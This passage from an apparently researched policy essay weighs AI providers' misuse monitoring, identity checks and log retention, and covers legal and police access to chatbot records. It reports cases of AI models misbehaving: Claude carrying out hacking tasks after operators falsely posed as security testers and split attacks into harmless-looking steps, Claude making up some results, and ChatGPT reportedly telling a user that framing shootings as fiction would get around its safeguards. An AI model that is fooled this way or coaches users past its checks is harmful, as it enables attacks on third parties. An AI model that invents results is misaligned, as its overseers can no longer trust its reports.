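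AI companies have no general equivalent of FinCEN, although they do send reports of child sexual abuse material to a common clearing house. A person banned by one chatbot company can therefore try another. Banks can exchange information more easily. More than 7,200 financial institutions had registered for a US sharing programme in 2025, and over 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned it. A similar system for AI could help companies detect an attack split among several providers. But it could also spread one company's mistake to all the others, and police would probably want to search the records when investigating unrelated crimes, as they do with bank reports.

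Banks get little feedback on their reports, and AI companies may get even less. Reg Report's *GAO lists 4 recommendations for improving communications about BSA/AML reporting* (2019) says that measures of how investigators use suspicious activity reports exist, but the government does not consistently share them with the banks that file the reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that GAO found FinCEN itself received only limited data from law enforcement. A bank may at least receive a subpoena that confirms investigators' interest, but an AI company that bans someone for suspected weapons work will rarely learn what that person intended.

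AI companies can partly make up for this by testing their classifiers on simulated attacks, as Anthropic does, but such tests don't show how many of the real customers the classifiers flag are innocent.

The incentives in Takáts's model also apply to AI, though unevenly. A visible refusal annoys a paying customer, so the provider has a commercial reason to avoid false alarms. Customers seldom notice when a provider keeps a conversation for longer or shows it to a reviewer, so they have less chance to complain. A company that fears blame for a missed attack is therefore more likely to overdo hidden monitoring than visible refusals.

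A legal duty to report dangerous users to the police could make this worse. If a government fined AI companies for missing an attacker but not for reporting innocent people, the model predicts that they would report users on weaker and weaker evidence. The companies could help police rank the reports by attaching full conversations, which banks cannot do. That would keep the reports more useful, but it would also give the police many innocent users' private conversations.

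## What checks and monitoring have caught at AI companies

Banks can estimate how many of their alerts lead to an investigation, but AI companies publish no comparable figure. The best evidence of what AI companies' monitoring catches therefore comes from individual cases. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 cover hacking, propaganda and the copying of models, but not planned violence, which a provider may refer to the police.

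### Two hacking campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code searched for ways into networks, sorted the stolen records, worked out what each victim could afford and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

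The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as security testing under official support contracts. A passport check would not have exposed this lie, but a request for proof of the contracts might have. Anthropic now asks some security firms for such proof before it relaxes Claude's restrictions.

Anthropic banned the accounts. It doesn't say what first exposed the criminal or whether it learned who the person was. It began developing a classifier for this kind of activity only after the case, which suggests that its existing classifiers were not good at recognising it. Anthropic described the instructions, the victims and the ransom notes in detail, which would have been hard without a record of the sessions. Stored text probably helped the investigation, whether or not it helped detect the attack.

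The second campaign was larger and more automated. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

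The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025, but that the deception had worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. It doesn't say how long the deception worked.

This case supports the providers' argument that they need to look beyond single requests, but it is weaker evidence that they need to keep the text. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, and a provider can count requests without storing their text. But many honest developers run software that sends requests just as fast, so a count alone would flag them too.

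The text was probably more useful after detection, because Anthropic had to know which organisations Claude had attacked in order to warn them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning further accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, because Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams.

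An identity check would probably have delayed this group more than it would delay a lone criminal trying to open an account quickly. But it is unlikely to have stopped the group, because a state intelligence service has the money and staff to obtain convincing documents.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Of the 16 million exchanges in the mass querying by three Chinese laboratories, MiniMax made more than 13 million, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, more than 150,000, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

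Anthropic detected the copying from the volume, repetition and narrow focus of the prompts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That request is harmless by itself, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. A provider can compare payments and timing without reading conversations, but it needs some record of the prompts to notice that they are variations of the same request.

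The account holders used false details, but Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data about Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. A provider can therefore sometimes identify people who have never shown it an identity document. This helps it detect misuse by a rival company, but an ordinary user with an invented name may also be less anonymous than they think.

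Anthropic gives no start dates for the campaigns. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

Identity checks look more useful in this case than in the other four, because the laboratories relied on about 24,000 accounts, and finding a different person to verify each one would have been slow and expensive. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and founders therefore face stricter checks too.

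Avis cites a researcher, interviewed by *Scientific American*, who worries that companies can't catch more sophisticated copying without violating everyone's privacy.

### The thefts from South Korean financial firms

The security company CrowdStrike, rather than an AI provider, revealed the next case. Its *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a series of data thefts between late September and early October 2026. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000, according to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

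CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single IP address. It found instructions for AI tools and histories of AI sessions in folders that the attacker had left open to the internet at that address and a related one. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that personal details in the sessions pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. But *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike cannot confirm that this person was the attacker. The chat logs central to this investigation were the attacker's own copies, so CrowdStrike's discovery did not depend on a provider's retention policy.

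It is unclear how much of the activity Anthropic could have seen. The attacker found weaknesses mainly with ARTEX, a free Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. He also used Claude Code, but ran some of those sessions on models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and from Grok's developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), the model behind the remaining sessions is unknown. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so finding its files there does not prove that Anthropic's servers received the prompts. Coker writes that the attacker asked Claude to help find groups that might buy the stolen data, so Anthropic may have seen a small but incriminating part of the campaign.

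An identity check at Anthropic would therefore probably not have stopped the thefts. CrowdStrike also thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek could have checked the reseller's identity without learning anything about the attacker.

Avis adds that the attacker told an AI assistant to write him a CV that presented him as a security researcher and included what the campaign had achieved. This complicates verification for programmes that accept past work as evidence of skill, because reviewers would also have to confirm that the applicant's targets had agreed to be attacked.

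### Two influence campaigns on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, reports that the company banned two groups of accounts. One group, apparently based in Russia, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The other, apparently in Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates these articles from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign lasted about 15 months.

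The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create the propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier trained only to recognise propaganda might have missed them. But their reports described the campaign openly. In one, they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis.

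Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operators were using AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught." Neither NPR nor Antoniuk reports how OpenAI first noticed the accounts.

The text of the conversations was clearly important here, but not entirely reliable. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, perhaps to impress their superiors, so OpenAI had to compare their claims with published news. Investigators should be equally careful with other conversations, because people also boast, invent stories and play roles with chatbots.

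OpenAI bars users in Russia, but the operators disguised their location. A document check would have been harder to get past, though it might still have failed. The operators had hired researchers in Latin America without telling them whom they were working for, and similar helpers could have passed the check for them.

Knowing a user's name would not necessarily have alerted a provider either, because it would still have needed a reason to suspect that person. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes an earlier investigation into Politology, a Russian influence network. Outside researchers found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to one of its named coordinators. They did not establish a link to the Latin American campaign.

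### The five cases side by side

The answers about identity checks in this table are judgements, because nobody can rerun the cases with a check in place.

| Case | What exposed it? | How long had it run? | Did the provider know who the user was? | Would an ID check have stopped it? | Did stored logs matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude | Anthropic does not say | About a month of reported activity | Anthropic does not say | Perhaps, if it included proof of the contracts | Probably, for reconstructing the attack |
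| State-linked espionage with Claude | Sustained activity | Unknown | Anthropic attributed it to a state-sponsored group, without naming individuals | Probably not, though it might have caused delay | Probably, for finding other accounts and victims |
| Mass querying of Claude | Patterns across accounts | Unknown | Not from the account details, but Anthropic traced the laboratories and some staff | It could have made the scheme much more expensive | Very probably, for comparing prompts |
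| South Korean thefts | Folders the attacker left open | Late September to early October 2026 | Unknown | Probably not | Yes, but the logs were the attacker's own |
| Influence campaigns on ChatGPT | The first signal is unclear, but operators' reports helped | About 15 months for Iran; since at least May 2026 for Russia | OpenAI identified likely countries, but not the individuals | Perhaps some of it | Yes, but some of the claims in them were false |

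None of the published accounts credits an identity check with exposing a campaign. This is partly because when a check turns someone away at sign-up, the provider has no campaign to investigate and nothing dramatic to publish. The cases are therefore better evidence about monitoring than about identity checks.

Monitoring reduced the harm in these cases but did not prevent it. It let Anthropic find an espionage campaign and warn some of the victims, which is a substantial benefit. But the intruders had already entered several networks, and the Iranian group had been publishing for more than a year.

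### Resold and borrowed accounts

An identity check shows who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. People resell accounts, lend them and open them under false identities. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

That network also mixed requests from the copying campaigns with those of unrelated customers, some of whom may have been ordinary people who wanted Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. To find the copying, Anthropic had to analyse traffic that included these customers' requests, and banning the accounts would have cut them off too.

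Nobody has a reliable count of unofficial resellers or their users, but researchers have tested what some of them sell. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. The genuine model answers these questions the same way each time, even if wrongly, while other models tend to answer differently. In controlled tests, this method detected all 155 swaps for a cheaper or similarly priced model and flagged none of the 16 genuine services.

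Fang and colleagues tested 28 services on six reselling platforms and found that seven did not match the model they advertised. Most of the seven claimed to offer expensive proprietary models. If all 28 had been honest, the test, with its 5% error threshold, should have produced no more than one or two false alarms. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites a separate audit of unofficial services in which 45.83% of checks failed. These figures cover only the services tested, and they measure deception of customers rather than misuse of models.

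A reseller receives each prompt before passing it to a model, so it can read the prompt and keep a copy. A customer who uses a reseller to avoid showing Anthropic a passport may reveal far more to a business they know nothing about. If the reseller secretly substitutes another model for Anthropic's, Anthropic never receives the prompt and cannot monitor it.

### Moving to models that nobody monitors

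Users who lose access to one company's model can also switch to another's, so a ban by one company may only inconvenience a group that uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who sought help with phishing and malware, and who also asked ChatGPT to research further automation with DeepSeek. It also links an influence campaign that Anthropic had exposed to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports attacks that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

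Downloadable models, which no provider can monitor, are a bigger problem, and they are not far behind closed models. Sebastian Raschka compared the two in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

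Supporters of checks can argue that this delay justifies them. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, even a few months' head start lets trusted defenders find and fix many of them before criminals have a similar tool. The delay is also longer in cybersecurity than it is overall, and cybersecurity is one of the areas where providers have concentrated their checks.

Critics can reply that the checks fall mainly on law-abiding users. A hospital's security team has to identify itself, accept data retention and wait for approval, while a criminal willing to use a slightly older model can download one without any of these steps. Honest customers lose privacy permanently, while the checks only delay criminals' access to each new capability.

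Which argument is stronger depends on the type of misuse. The two hacking campaigns Anthropic reported in 2025 used models that are now more than a year old. If the gaps in test scores reflect practical ability, criminals could now attempt similar campaigns with downloadable models. Propaganda and ordinary fraud need even less capability. For these purposes, checks on the newest models probably achieve little beyond inconvenience. Checks make more sense for a new capability, if defenders use the months before downloadable models catch up.

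The gap is also roughly the longest delay that checks can cause. If a criminal can already get the newest model through a stolen or resold account, the delay is shorter. But not everyone can easily run a powerful downloadable model. The South Korean attacker apparently paid a reseller for access to DeepSeek instead of running it himself. Companies that host downloadable models for others could monitor such customers, though they would have to bear the cost and would lose customers who value privacy.

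### What the companies' reports leave out

A company can only report the misuse it detects. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, and its accounts of the three Claude cases contain no estimate of how many similar campaigns it missed. A provider could make such an estimate without reading more customers' conversations, by hiring testers to stage attacks from ordinary accounts and counting how many its systems caught.

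The same reports don't include the number of innocent customers Anthropic investigated or banned. This number matters especially for distillation, because honest businesses also send many repetitive prompts, for example to sort documents or grade answers. Anthropic calls all 24,000 accounts fraudulent, but it has not published the evidence for each one or the number of other accounts it flagged and cleared.

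Deterrence is even harder to measure. Some people may give up on misusing Claude because they expect Anthropic to catch them, and others may go straight to a downloadable model. Neither group appears in a case report, so the five cases can't show how much deterrence helps.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 codes for tracked groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic bans millions of accounts, and readers cannot tell how typical the published cases are. OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence campaigns in two and a half years.

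These reports also serve the companies' interests. In its post on distillation, Anthropic argues that the copying strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it already supported and which hold back its Chinese competitors. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic ends its report on the espionage campaign by arguing that Claude is also crucial for defence, which gives customers a reason to keep buying it.

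OpenAI has a similar interest in some of its cases. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated posts criticising American data centres, which OpenAI relies on for its business. The case first appeared in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which begins with the company's mission to build "democratic AI". Such campaigns may be real, but they can also make it easier to dismiss genuine critics of data centres as foreign propagandists.

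Some of the details are unflattering to the companies, which is some evidence that they don't invent their cases. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written ransom notes and had made up some of its results during the espionage campaign. OpenAI gave the lowest impact rating to a campaign that spread false claims about ChatGPT's handling of user data, and said that most of the posts had drawn little or no attention.

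Outsiders can also check some of the claims. NPR points to a Peruvian news report of a school event like the one the Russian operators described, and to NBC's finding that one outlet had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists. Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is much harder to verify, because an auditor would need access to the company's customer usage records. That access would make the figures more credible, but it would also let more people see records that may include innocent customers' requests.

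## Where the collected records can go: breaches, courts and police

Thieves, courts and the police can all obtain the records a provider collects. In two large thefts of identity documents in 2025, the weak point was customer support.

### Stolen identity documents

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has to verify its customers' identities. Criminals bribed some of its overseas support agents, allegedly in India, to copy customer records. According to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*, the breach began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The criminals obtained photos of passports and other IDs, dates of birth, bank account numbers, balances and transaction histories.

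With these records, a criminal could pick out wealthy customers and contact them while posing as Coinbase. The company refused to pay the ransom and promised to repay customers the criminals had tricked into sending money. Fortune (2025) reports that Coinbase expected repairs and repayments to cost between $180 million and $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per person affected.

A 2025 breach exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform. Discord had collected the photos from people appealing its decisions about their age. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, but Discord disputes their numbers. Anthropic's flagged users are in a similar position to those Discord users when they send ID to get an account back.

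Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support contractor. 5CA denied that anyone had compromised its systems and suggested human error might be the cause, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). It is hard to know how much fraud followed, because victims of identity theft seldom learn where the thief got their documents.

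A user can change a stolen password in a minute, and the old one stops working, but replacing a passport costs money and often takes weeks. The new passport has a new number, but the holder's name, date of birth and face stay the same. A thief may still be able to use a scan of the old passport with any business that looks at the picture without checking with the issuing government whether the passport is valid.

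A face template is a set of numbers that software calculates from a photo to recognise someone. A company can cancel a stolen template and calculate a new one in a different format. But if the thief also has the selfie, cancelling the template doesn't help much, because the thief can try the photo on other companies' checks.

### What researchers found at Persona

Persona, which checks IDs for Anthropic, also works for OpenAI. In February 2026, three security researchers found that Persona had left source maps, files that turn a web page's compressed code back into readable code, on a public test site. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 2,500 files were accessible. They listed 269 possible checks on a person, and Persona's software could also compare faces with watchlists.

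The leak exposed code rather than passports. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026) writes for Persona that the company disabled the site within an hour of learning about the researchers' post and that no customer data leaked. Persona also told the security company Malwarebytes that none of its customers uses all 269 checks and that it does not work with any federal agency (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

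TheBlaze describes emails in which Persona's founder, Rick Song, said that OpenAI does not use the face comparison with watchlists and that Persona keeps data for at most three years. Three years is a long time for a passport scan to be at risk of theft, although Persona says its business customers control deletion, so they can presumably choose a shorter period.

One of the researchers, who writes as celeste, complains that Song's first reply ignored important questions, including one about a server with "openai-watchlistdb" in its name. The name doesn't show how anyone used the server, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI screens users' faces. But even after the leak, ordinary users had no way to find out which of the 269 checks a company had run on them.

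Companies can leak conversations too. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats.

### Other people's lawsuits

A court can make a provider keep conversations that users have deleted. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free users, most individual subscribers, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). Wang rejected users' requests to intervene in the case.

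OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under this order ended in September 2025. By then it had spent months storing conversations that people believed they had deleted. Customers with ZDR avoided this because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and the lawyers had to keep the chats confidential. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

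The confidentiality rules and the removal of names lower the risk considerably, but someone who describes a rare illness, an employer and a small town may still be recognisable.

People can also seek a particular user's data through the courts. OpenAI (2026) says it answers valid civil requests only as the law permits, and that it notifies the user before disclosing anything, "where legally possible and appropriate". This notice gives the user a chance to object, which the people whose chats were in the sample of 20 million did not have.

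### Demands from governments

OpenAI discloses user data to governments only in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI and Anthropic count requests for content (prompts and responses) separately from requests for other information, such as a subscriber's name. Anthropic notes that US police can use a search warrant to demand content.

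| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The total for OpenAI grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but it is still tiny for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts. It complied with 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests, so it does not hand over conversations whenever an official claims urgency.

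These counts show how many accounts OpenAI disclosed data from, but not how many it had to search. In a case that became public in October 2025, US investigators knew some of the prompts that the suspected administrator of child abuse websites had typed into ChatGPT, but not who he was. They obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to identify the user. To answer such a warrant, a provider may have to search the conversations of many people who are not suspects. Investigators identified the man by other means, but if OpenAI had verified his identity, they could have obtained his passport details through the warrant.

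### How US law protects records that a company holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. But in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such protection for his account records. He had shared the information with the bank voluntarily, so the government could obtain it with a subpoena, which is much easier to get than a warrant. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine.

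In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to extend the doctrine to long-term records of a phone's location. People can hardly avoid creating these records, which reveal a great deal about their lives. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the case covered days or months of location data from a phone company and left open whether the same limit applied to a few hours of data from a company such as Google.

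In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, which lets them ask a company which phones were near a place at a certain time. The Supreme Court ruled six to three on June 29, 2026, that this was a search, even though the police wanted only two hours of data and Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

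*Chatrie* concerns location, so it does not settle how the Fourth Amendment applies to chatbots. It still helps chatbot users, because the usual argument against them is that they chose to give their words to a company, and Chatrie had also chosen to share his location. A conversation about an illness or a marriage can reveal more about someone than two hours of their movements, so it would be odd to protect the conversation less.

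The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the court left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. Their decisions could matter for warrants that require a company to identify who typed a particular prompt, since those also involve searching many people's records to find one suspect.

Identity files may get less protection than conversations. A passport scan that a customer gives a company to open an account closely resembles the bank records in *Miller*. Police might therefore be able to get a verified name with a subpoena, even where they would need a warrant for the chats.

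The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts when some online services may disclose their users' communications, but it's unclear whether it covers chatbots. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The dispute was about whether to keep chat logs in a lawsuit secret, so the judge did not rule on police access. Other courts may disagree with the finding. If the act does not cover chatbots, it would not stop a provider from volunteering a user's chats to the police or giving them to a divorce lawyer who has a subpoena.

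### The European test

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, and people keep their rights over data they give to a company. A provider that monitors chats to prevent misuse will often rely on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis. It must then show that the monitoring is necessary for a legitimate purpose and that users' rights do not outweigh that purpose. It has to use less data if that would achieve the same result.

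The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for using face templates to identify people, and it forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A regulator could therefore ask a provider why it stores every conversation for 30 days instead of only those that a classifier flags. The provider would need evidence that it can find some attacks only by comparing many requests.

The EU's highest court applied a similar test to governments in 2014, when it struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for at least six months. The law covered people with no link to crime, and the court found it went further than strictly necessary. The ruling suggests that a European law requiring AI companies to keep everyone's chats would face a serious challenge, though it does not ban companies from keeping their own logs.

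European police can obtain data through legal demands. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires companies that host users' content to alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty covers private chatbot conversations.

### Reports that providers must make

When online providers become aware of child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police, and to keep the material for a year. A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement cannot override this requirement. The law does not require companies to search for the material, partly because a court might treat a compulsory scan as a government search that needs a warrant.

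OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Authorities therefore get far more information from providers' reports than from their own requests. These reports usually concern a file that is itself illegal. Deciding whether to report a conversation about violence is much harder, because the provider has to predict what the user will do.

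### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

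OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (Vancouver Sun, 2026).

What happened inside OpenAI is disputed. The government of British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested this claim. An article critical of OpenAI by the law firm Edelson, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, gives a similar account, in which about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some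 wanted to contact the police.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the police released her name. An ID check might have kept her out, or at least made it harder to return. Her case supports identity checks better than the hacking cases do, because a teenager is much less likely than a spy agency to have a convincing false passport. However, she could still have used another company's chatbot.

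### When OpenAI calls the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers in June 2025 had not found "credible and imminent planning." The attack came eight months later, so it may well not have been imminent then. A rule that requires imminence will exclude many early warnings, including ones that leave time for someone to help.

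OpenAI has changed how it applies the rule more than it has changed the wording:

- **August 2025:** OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to Al-Sibai.
- **February 2026:** O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now report the account it had banned in June 2025.
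- **April 2026:** OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.

OpenAI's published rule still includes the word "imminent", although the company says it would now report an account whose owner carried out an attack eight months later. Users therefore can't tell from the rule what will lead to a report. OpenAI has not published how many users it reports to the police for violence, how many of them were innocent, or what the police did.

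The rule covers harm to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. OpenAI instead directs these users to crisis services, and it may alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

### How low the threshold should be

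The best argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack can kill many people, while an unnecessary police visit is unpleasant. The police can also check things that a chatbot company cannot, such as whether a user has guns or has threatened a classmate. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but nobody can know what officers would have found or been allowed to do eight months earlier.

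Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was, because the public knows about the one user who went on to kill but not about the others who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners will attack someone.

| Rule | Reports to the police | Future attackers reported | Reports per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
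| Report only the most alarming accounts | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| Report every banned account | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The lower threshold identifies three more attackers but produces 9,500 more reports, or nearly 3,200 for each additional attacker. Many of those reports would concern people who were angry, unwell or writing a story. Police would also have less time for each report, so they might overlook the two attackers the higher threshold had identified.

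Reviewers can't clear everyone who says they are writing fiction. CP24 cites a *Mother Jones* article saying that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. But novelists and game designers have honest reasons to write about shootings in detail. To tell them apart from people using fiction as a cover, a reviewer has to read more of the conversation, which may show, for example, that a user who claims to be writing a novel never asks about characters or plot but keeps asking about a real school.

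A police visit can also do harm. OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The danger is greater for someone in a mental health crisis, especially if armed officers expect violence. Some people may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them.

Providers seem justified in reporting accounts that several trained reviewers find alarming, even when violence is not imminent. This account apparently met that standard, so the case gives little support for reporting every user a classifier flags. The response to a report matters as much as the threshold for making one, because an early report is easier to justify if it leads to a conversation with a mental health worker than if it sends armed officers to someone's home.

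### Canada's response

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. OpenAI made voluntary promises to provide direct points of contact for Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg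 Free Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

The bill leaves important details to later regulations. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, indicates that companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content, except possibly for child sexual abuse material. An opinion article in the *Epoch Times* warns that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue and unclear duties would push companies to be overcautious. Takáts's model of bank reporting predicts the same if companies face penalties only for missed cases. Clear guidelines could reduce the problem, particularly if they also told companies what not to report.

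The Canadian constitution limits how far such a law can go. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, which is close to the European test.

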